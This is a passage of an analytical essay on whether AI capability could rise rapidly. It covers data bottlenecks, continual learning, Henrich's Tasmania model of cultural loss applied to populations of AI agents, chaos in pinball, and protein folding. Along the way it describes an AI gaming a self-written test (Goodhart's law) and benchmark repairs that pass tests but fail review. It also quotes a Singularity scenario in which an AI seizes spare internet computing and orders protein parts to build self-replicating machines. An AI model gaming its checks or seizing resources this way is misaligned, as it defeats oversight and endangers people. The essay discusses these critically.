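Some of this knowledge is missing only because nobody recorded it. A camera or a screen recording can capture much tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words, and companies have begun to pay for such records. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025), a podcast host and another prominent sceptic of a very fast rise in AI capability, describes robotics companies going into a thousand homes to learn how people pick up dishes and fold laundry. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on doctors and other experts who write questions and model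 answers. Millidge compares this to the old expert systems, whose builders tried to program specialists' knowledge by hand, much as Lenat's staff did for Cyc.

Cameras cannot record what has not happened yet, however. For example, nobody knows whether diners will like a new restaurant until it opens. Reed uses cases like this to answer people who expect better algorithms to solve the problem.

Their hope rests on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example. Reed doubts that it has improved as much as people think, and cites analysts who attribute most of the progress to better data. He adds that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. That is correct, but few tasks have none. Patel points out that people need very little training to operate today's robots by remote control, even though they have no recordings of the task to study. They bring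 skills from the rest of their lives and then produce their own examples by trying. A lack of recorded data therefore prevents learning only if the learner needs that data in advance. Reed can fairly reply that the operator still needed a robot, so the remaining disagreement is about how much practice an able learner needs.

An AI system might instead practise in simulation. Reed objects that a system shut in a data centre could not tell whether its practice was making it better, because it would have only its own tests to go by. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An AI might write a test of how well its successor would do as president, train the successor to pass it, and end up with a system that passes the test without being good at the job. Reed also makes an argument he calls Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, although he notes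 that Ludwig von Mises made it first. People reveal what they want by what they buy and choose, so the information a simulator would need about them does not exist until they act.

He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within minutes the other players have made the plan useless. The example shows that simulation can still do part of the job. Copies of an AI could play one another in thousands of simultaneous games and learn the rules, the openings and the common blunders. They would not find out how Reed's friends behave when somebody breaks an alliance. Sutton goes further than Reed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system must keep updating its picture of it,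 and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". (They have founded a company to build systems that learn this way.)

Reed concludes that superhuman ability in most fields will arrive only as fast as companies put AI to work in them. He makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, because an AI company does these things itself and can learn from its own use of AI. A company could also build its own factories and have its workers wear cameras, but that would be slow and expensive.

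### Code compared with other work

If Reed is right, AI systems should improve quickly at tasks where the written record is the work itself, and slowly at tasks that people have only written about. Mathematics fits this prediction, since FrontierMath scores have risen rapidly.

Code is the other obvious case, but its benchmark scores overstate the models' ability. The benchmark SWE-bench tests models on real problems from public software projects and accepts a repair if it passes automatic tests. Reed cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the accepted repairs. So even in a field with an excellent written record, the score leaves out much of what experienced people look for.

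The finding is compatible with real progress on the benchmark. If maintainers always reject half of the repairs that pass, a model whose score doubles from 40 to 80 per cent also doubles its share of acceptable repairs, from 20 to 40 per cent. Goodhart's law would apply if training raised the score while the maintainers' rejection rate climbed. To detect that, researchers would need the rejection rate for a series of models and for human programmers, whose working repairs maintainers also sometimes reject.

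Computer use is a more revealing comparison. It covers tasks in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs, such as ordering a product or submitting a tax form. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use systems by the end of 2026. Patel's June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, still describes progress as much slower than in coding and mathematics. Yet success at computer use is easy to measure, because anyone can check whether the right product was ordered.

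According to the essay, this is because a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each have their own copy of a software project, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of common programs such as Slack and Gmail, but this still takes a lot of labour. The essay predicts that computer use will improve quickly once models can build accurate imitations themselves.

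Identical starting points are valuable because they allow many attempts at the same problem. To distinguish a strategy that works 55 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent, an experimenter needs roughly 1,600 attempts at each by the usual statistical standards. A thousand agents with copies of one software project could make all 3,200 attempts in four rounds, but nobody can run the same election 3,200 times. This calculation assumes, however, that the learner sees only whether it won or lost. A candidate also sees polls, donations and how audiences react, and someone who understands how these are connected can learn a good deal from one campaign.

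The comparison can't isolate the effect of the written record. Patel names other disadvantages of computer use, including the small amount of good visual material in pre-training and the space that video takes up while a model works. Companies may also have tried harder at coding because they need it themselves. The slow progress shows that a clear score is not enough for fast progress, and it shifts the emphasis from Reed's missing records to how hard it is to repeat a trial.

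### Learners that need less practice

According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI companies are betting that training models on millions of tasks with clear scores will produce a general ability to handle long, open-ended work. A model would then learn each new job by doing it. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so a model that could hold six months of experience in its context window (the material it can take into account at one time) might need no further training.

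Models already learn from feedback to some extent. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) recalls writing essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and tells it what was wrong, and its later suggestions are good. The model improves after a few examples of his taste, far fewer than training on a new task normally takes.

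It is less clear that such learning extends to months of work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when users give it long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Reed adds that companies have used reinforcement learning heavily for more than a year without showing convincingly that it transfers widely. Neither observation rules out transfer.

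Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. But it predicts that AI systems will first become superhuman at AI research and then design an algorithm that learns from very few examples. With that algorithm, nobody would have to collect millions of recordings of every job.

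Patel finds this very implausible. People have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find it. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because people can build things that surpass them, as DeepMind's engineers did when they made a program that played Go far better than they did. Patel also asks why companies spend so much on teaching models to make PowerPoint slides if they expect a general learner soon. They may want customers in the meantime. Patel also considers another explanation, that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it.

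Reed objects that researchers in a data centre could not tell which learning algorithm was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They do have some, since they could withhold a programming language or a family of games from training and count how many examples each algorithm needed to master it. A good learner can also do well on problems that played no part in its design, as people do when they learn to fly aircraft with brains that evolved among foragers. But an algorithm that masters unfamiliar games quickly might still be slow to learn how to run a company, and researchers would have to try it in companies to find out.

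Even if Forethought is right and such a learner appears, it would still have to wait for results. For example, a new employee might spend five months reading, asking questions and learning the software, and one month waiting to see how decisions turn out. Patel notes that an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. If the five months shrank to almost nothing, the AI would be ready in about one month, six times faster than the employee. These numbers are invented, and a better reasoner may need fewer decisions to learn the same lesson. But sample efficiency only reduces the number of results a learner needs, not the time each one takes to arrive. Forethought's reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that AI systems need millions of examples, but it does not by itself show that capability could rise within days in work where results take months.

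### Learning on the job

Language models largely lack continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge without losing what was there before. A human employee keeps what she learns, but developers fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and conversations do not change them.

Patel compares the result to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the instrument, however good the notes become, because the skill is tacit and each student starts without practice.

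Written notes leave out information even in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, condenses a long session into a summary so that it can continue. Patel finds that it then often undoes an improvement he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out why they had made it. The explorers who ate unroasted nardoo had similarly copied a practice incompletely.

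Changing the internal values would avoid the notes but cause a different problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network stores what it knows across all its connections, so training it on something new overwrites what was there. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it more than 35 years ago. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually.

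Experts disagree about how soon AI developers will find an equivalent. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, he expected companies to release early, partial versions within a year and to need another five to ten years to reach human level. In his June 2026 essay, he still treats the problem as unsolved. The blogger Zvi replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would build their work around what the models can do. He may well be right, but transforming the economy requires much less than gaining abilities no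 human has.

Agents already in wide use could supply much of the practice that Reed says is missing. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, between 30 and 50 per cent of an AI company's computing goes to serving users, and this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet use is where a model is exposed to the tacit knowledge of particular organizations and makes the mistakes that matter. On this view, Reed is right that deployment supplies the data, but the world need not wait long for deployment because much of it has already happened. Customers would still have to agree to share what the agents see, as Reed points out.

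This experience can be scored without experts. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. A cook's assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, instead of from an expert's opinion of the recipe. An expert who judges ideas in advance will mark down good ones that he fails to appreciate, which limits what the system can discover. Grounded rewards remove that limit but often arrive late. A language course, for example, may end in an exam after a year. For an agent that tries to reduce global warming, Silver and Sutton suggest measurements of carbon dioxide. These would take years to show the effect of a policy, and they would also reflect everything else that had happened in that time.

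Patel thinks AI capabilities could rise rapidly if companies solve continual learning. Copies of one model would work in every occupation and pool what they learned, and the combined system might become superintelligent without a better algorithm. He does not expect one company to get far ahead, because rivals would copy each partial solution. He also expects diminishing returns. Each of the first thousand agents working as consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others had not.

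Adding more agents also does not make the results of a decision come sooner. A million agents working for one month accumulate about 83,000 years of experience, but none of them has seen how a decision turned out two months later. Company archives could fill part of this gap, because they contain decisions people made years ago and some evidence of how those turned out. They help much less with a decision that nobody has tried.

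## What a population can learn: Tasmania and groups of AI agents

Patel's million agents would form a population of learners, and anthropologists have long asked how a population's size affects what it can know. Their best-known case is Tasmania, whose people seem to have lost useful tools after the sea cut them off from Australia. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains the losses with a model in which skills improve or decay depending on how many people learn from one another. The model also gives some idea of what might change if the learners were machines that can copy one another exactly.

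### What the Tasmanians lost

People walked to Tasmania across a land bridge about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the bridge and eventually left 200 kilometres of water between the Tasmanians and everyone else. When Europeans arrived 10,000 years later, the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of net.

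Some of the missing tools may never have existed in Tasmania, but others disappeared after the sea rose. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools vanished from the record. Henrich suspects that warm clothing disappeared too, because wear marks on similar tools suggest that people used them to make such clothing. When Europeans arrived, they met Tasmanians who slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on their bare skin.

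Fish bones also vanished, about 3,800 years ago. Before that, fish may have supplied a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat, yet the people whom Europeans met found the idea of eating it disgusting. (One archaeologist thinks the early fish bones came from the guts of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in later deposits while fish bones do not, and adds that his argument works without the fish.)

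Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego to test whether the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth the trouble in their climate. The Fuegians lived ten degrees further south in a similar landscape with constant cold winds. They also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, seal nets, bird snares and barbed spears, and wore sewn capes, moccasins and leggings. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had a tropical climate but little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest equipment for getting food.

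These comparisons count against the climate explanation, but they involve only a few peoples, who differed in many ways besides isolation.

### Henrich's model

In the model, every learner in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Nearly all end up less skilled than that person. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Average skill can therefore rise despite the losses in copying.

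Henrich describes the copies with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the upper side. The quantity α is the copying loss, or how far the most common copy falls below the original. The quantity β measures how widely the attempts vary. In a population of N learners, the best person is ahead of the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of the original by α − εβ, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Subtracting this shortfall from the lead gives the change in each generation:

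change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Skills grow when the right-hand side is positive, which requires N to be greater than e^(α/β − ε). If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. If α is only four times β, it is about 31. The difference is so large because successes become rare very quickly as a skill gets harder to copy. With a ratio of 4, about one learner in 55 surpasses the person he copies, while with a ratio of 8 only about one in 3,000 does. (The threshold can be lower than 3,000 because the rare successes are sometimes large.)

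Jones, the archaeologist on whose work Henrich relies, estimated that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich puts the number of learners at 800 to 1,000, allowing for children, older people and crafts that only one sex practised. A skill with a ratio of 8 would decay among that many learners but improve slowly among 4,000. A skill with a ratio of 4 would improve in both cases. The model is therefore consistent with Tasmanian stone tools becoming somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The agreement is only qualitative, however, because Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

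The model also explains why lost skills might stay lost. If a gifted Tasmanian had reinvented a good fishing net, there would have been too few learners to choose from, and each later generation would probably have made slightly worse nets until people stopped making them. If the skills had instead been lost by accident, as when the only two experts die in the same winter, useful tools should have come back from time to time and spread.

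### How long a skill survives

Copying fidelity matters even without the rest of the model. Suppose each holder of a skill teaches one successor, and each handover succeeds with probability p. On average, the chain lasts for 1/(1 − p) handovers, counting the one that fails. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent halves the failure rate and so doubles the average length from 10 handovers to 20. At 99 per cent, the average is 100.

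Learners easily lose a step when they copy a long procedure, as the nardoo case showed. Making a Fuegian arrow with a bone tip took 14 steps, seven tools and four types of wood. If learners got each step right 95 per cent of the time, the full procedure would last only about two handovers on average from one arrow maker to the next. At 99 per cent, it would last between seven and eight.

The Tasmanians were isolated for about 400 generations. If a skill passed through a single chain of people, one per generation, each handover would need to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time for the skill to have even odds of lasting that long. Skills usually had many holders, so a break in one chain did little harm as long as others continued, and a large population had more chains. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, reports that culture is also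 more likely to accumulate when teaching and language make transmission more accurate.

### The case against Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and Henrich's reading of the record. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact archaeologists can show the Tasmanians gave up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and grinding the broken end. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, mined ochre, and taught one another many songs, dances and stories. All of these were probably harder to learn than making a bone point.

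This objection is serious because the model predicts that a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often had to tow while swimming in cold water. When Henrich and eight colleagues answered the criticism, they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this case.

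Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn from the most skilled person in the population. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations population size had no effect on skill if everyone copied only a parent or only the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. With p at 0.1, skills change at a tenth of the speed, but the threshold number of learners stays the same. The effect of population size disappears only if p is exactly zero. Field studies suggest that people commonly learn from their parents first and then from anyone who does noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for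 example, learn from great hunters.

The reply deals well with that point but less well with the fact that a loss of skill need not make people adopt simpler tools. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease, and then catches only 90. Its members could switch to hand lines, as Henrich's account assumes. They could also keep using the nets, since they have fewer people to feed, or spend more time practising.

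The comparative evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one of 10 societies in Oceania and one of 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food. The other six did not, and most of these supported environmental risk as the explanation.

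Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A band of fifty that regularly meets its neighbours may draw on the knowledge of thousands. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Few researchers can count the people who shared information in a past society, and a defender can always suppose that a small group with good tools had many contacts outside it.

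### What happens in the laboratory

In an experiment, Derex and a team in Montpellier had 366 male students make arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer screen. The team concluded that larger groups produced better tools, according to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and found that larger groups did worse. Derex and his colleagues replied that how well groups perform and how well individuals perform are different questions.

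A larger group can do better than a smaller one even if each of its members is less likely to succeed. Suppose each member of a pair has a 20 per cent chance of making a good net, and each member of a group of sixteen has a 10 per cent chance. The pair will have at least one good net 36 per cent of the time, and the larger group about 81 per cent. The larger group is better off only if its other members can pick out the good net and copy it.

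Other experiments also gave conflicting results on group size. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and reported that larger groups helped. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 students make paper planes and found the opposite. Some students formed chains of eight generations, in which each newcomer examined one, two or four planes from the previous generation, depending on the chain, and then built one. Others worked alone and built eight planes each.

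As the theory predicts, newcomers who saw four planes had more variety to choose from, and the best plane they saw was better. But their chains did not improve. With one plane to copy, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over the eight generations. With two planes it rose by 0.22 metres and with four it fell by 0.23 metres, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The people who worked alone gained 1.38 metres, but each of them had eight attempts, so the comparison is not quite fair.

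Fay and colleagues think the larger groups overloaded people's working memory, which holds about four items at a time. To copy a plane, a student had to remember what it looked like, how it was folded and how far it flew. Raters who compared photographs of successive planes found that they resembled each other less in the chains where students saw more planes. In the formula's terms, α had increased along with N.

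This also helps to explain why the experiments disagree. In Derex's study, each student could pick one person's work from a ranked list. In another study, which used image editing and knots, students knew everyone's score and mostly copied the most successful person. The plane makers had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. More learners seem to help when each newcomer can easily find the best work and ignore the rest.

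### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna call a community whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". They argue that its capacity to innovate depends on how many members it has, how connected they are, how accurately they pass on ideas, and how varied their knowledge and ways of thinking are. They cite research on American patents which found that, between 1880 and 1940, more populous counties produced more patents per person, especially if their residents had varied backgrounds. Among people with the same surname, those with more diverse neighbours filed more patents, which suggests that an inventor's surroundings mattered as well as family.

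Too much connection can hold a population back. If everyone hears of every success at once, they may all adopt the first good solution and neglect one that would have become better with more work. For example, more than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range from 1908, and electric cars nearly disappeared from American roads for a century. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) tested the effect of connection on people and learning programs that made virtual artefacts together. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, and large populations with only partial connections between groups did best.

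### Putting machines into the model

Henrich built his model for people who make nets and spears, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

If machines only copy one another, and do so perfectly, both α and β are zero and the formula gives no change. But a computer can keep an original file safe while a thousand copies try out changes to it. A failed change wastes only the attempt, because the original is still there. The copying loss is then close to zero, while the attempts still vary.

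This table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| Copying loss | 1,000 learners | 4,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 8β | −0.5 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| α = 4β | +3.5 | +4.9 | +10.4 |
| α = 0 | +7.5 | +8.9 | +14.4 |

If nothing is lost in copying, even a small population improves quickly, so a group of AI agents would not need to be as large as a human society to avoid Tasmania's supposed fate. In the formula, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from a thousand learners to a million less than doubles it, from 7.5 to 14.4.

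Shorter generations could make a much larger difference. If agents needed one hour to copy the best method, try variations and compare the results, they could complete about 219,000 rounds in a 25-year human generation. This pace is possible only if the results arrive within the hour.

The other danger is that copies of one model are too alike. Henrich notes that β is small when learners tend to make the same mistakes. If a million copies with no copying loss have only a tenth of the spread assumed in the table, their gain falls from 14.4 to 1.4, about what two or three learners with the full spread would achieve.

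Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same problem can produce different attempts, and developers can also mix models from different companies. But some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, lists loss of diversity as a characteristic failure of systems that learn from their own output. It also describes a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and they pulled each text towards the reviser's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors.

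Instant sharing could make this worse. Agents that all read the same archive are as closely connected as a population can be, and they may settle on one approach as American drivers settled on petrol. Developers could divide them into teams that exchange results only occasionally. That would delay the spread of each success, but when each round takes an hour, a day's delay might be acceptable if it keeps a second approach in development.

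### Recognizing the better attempt

The formula also assumes that learners can tell who is best. If they cannot, and choose someone at random, population size does not matter. N is effectively 1, its logarithm is zero, and a million copies progress no faster per generation than one.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the AI literature. They rank ways of judging an improvement from the strongest (formal proof checkers) to the weakest (a model's assessment of its own work). Systems have shown more self-improvement when the method was stronger. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the recent systems in the survey therefore rely on external checks, such as running the code or consulting a source.

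Machines that have a reliable way to judge attempts avoid the difficulty that Fay's students had. If its simulator predicts flight well, a program can score a hundred thousand paper-plane designs and pass on only the best, without keeping the others in memory. In work where attempts can be judged only by their results for customers or patients, extra copies of an agent help only as far as somebody can collect and compare those results.

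### Whether AI agents have a culture yet

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that language models lack a culture of their own. Much of the research that might prove him wrong is very recent: 74 per cent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey appeared in 2026. The survey classifies the improvements a system makes while in use by how long they last. A revised answer lasts until the task ends, an adjustment to the system's internal values lasts for the session, and changes to what engineers call the harness can accumulate indefinitely.

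The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and library of skills. An agent that solves a problem can save the solution in the library, and a later agent can use it, alter it and save the new version. AlphaEvolve's pool of successful programs works similarly, and Levy's "cultural ratchet" needs a store like these. Some systems, such as the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rewrite their own code.

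A skill library has an advantage over human tradition because a saved program runs identically for every agent that opens it. Even a procedure with hundreds of steps can be passed on any number of times with practically no copying errors. Notes in ordinary language are less reliable, as Patel found with Claude Code's summaries. In the model's terms, α is near zero for the program but not for the judgement about when to use it.

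Through cumulative culture, people have built up both solutions and better ways of finding them, such as writing, arithmetic and controlled experiments. Chen and colleagues mention a failure called "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next, but it builds up no knowledge of research methods and so gets no better at doing research.

This distinction matters for a hard take-off. If methods stay the same, so do α and β, and each round adds about as much as the last. Progress could still be fast if the rounds are short. For it to accelerate, agents would have to pass on methods that raise β, lower α or shorten the round, as writing and printing did for people.

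The survey gives only a rough picture of how far this has gone. Its classification relied mostly on keywords and was checked by one person, and the median paper was only months old. AI companies publish only some of what they do, so the most advanced systems may be missing. Nearly all of the published work concerns improvement against a fixed standard, and people still audit the results in most of it.

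Agents can communicate heavily without forming a culture. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but one cannot tell from that count whether techniques improved as they passed from one agent to another.

A more direct test would resemble the chains of paper planes. Researchers could give one new group of agents an earlier group's archive, give another group nothing, and compare how many trials each needed on problems that neither the archive nor the models' training covered. They could repeat the comparison over several generations with the same underlying model, so that any progress had to come from the archive. If the reduction in trials kept growing, the agents would be accumulating methods as well as answers. Chen and colleagues know of no measurement in their 1,250 papers that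 follows how a single system's methods develop in this way.

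## Pinball, proteins and medicines, where knowledge needs experiments

A million agents with a perfect shared archive still cannot look up the result of an experiment that nobody has performed. This is Kevin Kelly's main objection to "thinkism". In his essay on The Technium, he imagines an AI cleverer than any human appearing in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly quotes a scenario from people who expect a sudden "Singularity". Within hours, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and learns to design artificial proteins. It emails its designs to companies that make proteins to order, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly thinks this plan confuses intelligence with work. An AI could read every paper about cells and still not know how they age, because nobody has yet made the observations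 needed to answer the question. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

These examples involve different kinds of delay. Engineers take years to build a collider, though better engineers might build one faster. A mouse takes two or three years to grow old, regardless of how clever the researchers are. Kelly also accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, and would ask questions that no human would think of. He rejects only the idea that discoveries would follow within hours or days.

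### What practice is for

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, argues in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that people overrate trial and error because they misunderstand what it does. A rule of thumb tells someone which action to take in a certain environment to reach a certain goal. Ruthenis argues that the environment and the goal already determine the right action, so someone who fully understood how the environment worked could derive the rule without practising. Trials would then be useful only because they reveal how the environment works.

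Suppose you forgot tic-tac-toe and someone explained the rules again. You would probably see at once that the centre square is a good first move, without playing random games to find out. Similarly, a mathematician who hears a new theorem in a familiar field does not learn to use it by trying random strings of symbols. Ruthenis thinks practice seems indispensable because it is usually the easiest way to learn how something works, and because people rely on fast intuitions they trained by practice.

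Several readers objected that Ruthenis had assumed knowledge that people need experience to get. The rules of tic-tac-toe fit into two sentences, but a cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and nobody fully understands how they interact. One reader noted that the essay gave no example of a major technology that people had developed without trial and error.

Ruthenis admitted that the essay should have dealt with environments whose workings are hidden, and gave rockets as an example. Engineers could learn everything they needed from small-scale tests and experiments on other things, then build a rocket that worked first time. They don't, because it would cost far more than building prototypes. On this view, the information has to come from experiments, but these need not be attempts at the task itself, which could save a lot of time. If short experiments on cells showed how a treatment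 for ageing worked, researchers wouldn't have to wait for patients to grow old. But they would first have to establish that the short experiments predict the long-term result, and in medicine they often don't.

Another reader worried about how errors accumulate. If a plan has twenty steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only about a 36 per cent chance of working first time. But if the planner can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, finishing the plan will take an average of about 21 attempts at individual steps. Testing steps in the world can therefore replace much of the foresight the planner would otherwise need, provided that each check is quick and no failure is fatal.

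### Twelve bounces

Some things remain unpredictable even to someone who knows all the rules. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how soon a ball's path becomes unpredictable on an idealized pinball table. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of L between neighbours. The ball rolls without friction and bounces off the disks perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible.

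Imagine two launches at the same speed and in the same direction, on paths a tiny distance e apart. How far off centre a ball strikes a disk determines the angle θ of the surface it meets, because the off-centre distance is R sin θ. A difference of e in that distance therefore changes the angle by e/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles the difference in angle, and the two paths then spread apart as they cross the gap. When they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

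2L × e / (R cos θ).

Since cos θ is at most 1, each bounce multiplies the original error by at least 2L/R. With disks 2 centimetres in radius and gaps of 5 centimetres, this factor is 5.

Over twelve bounces, an initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. A better launcher could not reduce the error much, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain, and that error would grow too.

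The calculation also shows that better instruments do little to help someone who only watches. To predict one more bounce, the launcher must be five times more accurate. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the size of a disk after between three and four bounces. With one a million times more accurate, this takes about twelve.

Heninger concludes that chaos, meaning this rapid growth of small errors, limits how well even a superintelligence could play. But he also explains that professionals get high scores by mostly keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that earns many points and returns it to the flippers.

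Critics used this observation against him. In the discussion below the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a later reviewer accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion about skill. The reviewer quotes the essayist Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the same reasoning would prove that humans cannot plan either. It argues that the useful question is how much of the world's predictable structure people have yet to find, which chaos theory cannot answer.

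A player can also correct errors before they grow. If a machine could see the ball and nudge it to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error at the next disk would usually be about half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. The critics are right that chaos sets no general limit on what an intelligent player can achieve. But their remedy requires the machine to keep observing and nudging the ball, and it would still have to wait for the ball to roll.

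One of Ruthenis's readers used a real pinball table to estimate how much hands-on experience an intelligent learner needs. Real tables have worn patches and uneven bumpers, so even a superintelligence would need more than a photograph to play like an expert. But it wouldn't need the thousands of games that a human expert plays, because it could roll a ball across the surface in several directions, bounce it off each bumper at several angles, and film the results. If 160 such measurements were enough and each took ten seconds, the survey would take less than half an hour. A thousand games of three minutes each would take 50 hours, about 110 times as long.

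Ruthenis and this reader agree that measurements can replace practice, and disagree mainly about how much is left to measure. The reader describes the choice as between fitting 500 years of research into 50 years, a tenfold speed-up, and fitting it into five weeks, a speed-up of about 5,200 times. Ruthenis expects that far more can be worked out from existing data than people have managed so far, and gives protein structure as the example.

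### What AlphaFold inferred

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment has usually taken months or years for each protein. By 2021 they knew billions of sequences but had determined only about 100,000 shapes.

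Physics determines a protein's shape, so a computer could in principle simulate the folding atom by atom, but such simulations need too much computing and are not accurate enough, even for proteins of moderate size. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind program that predicts the shape mainly from evidence from evolution and known structures.

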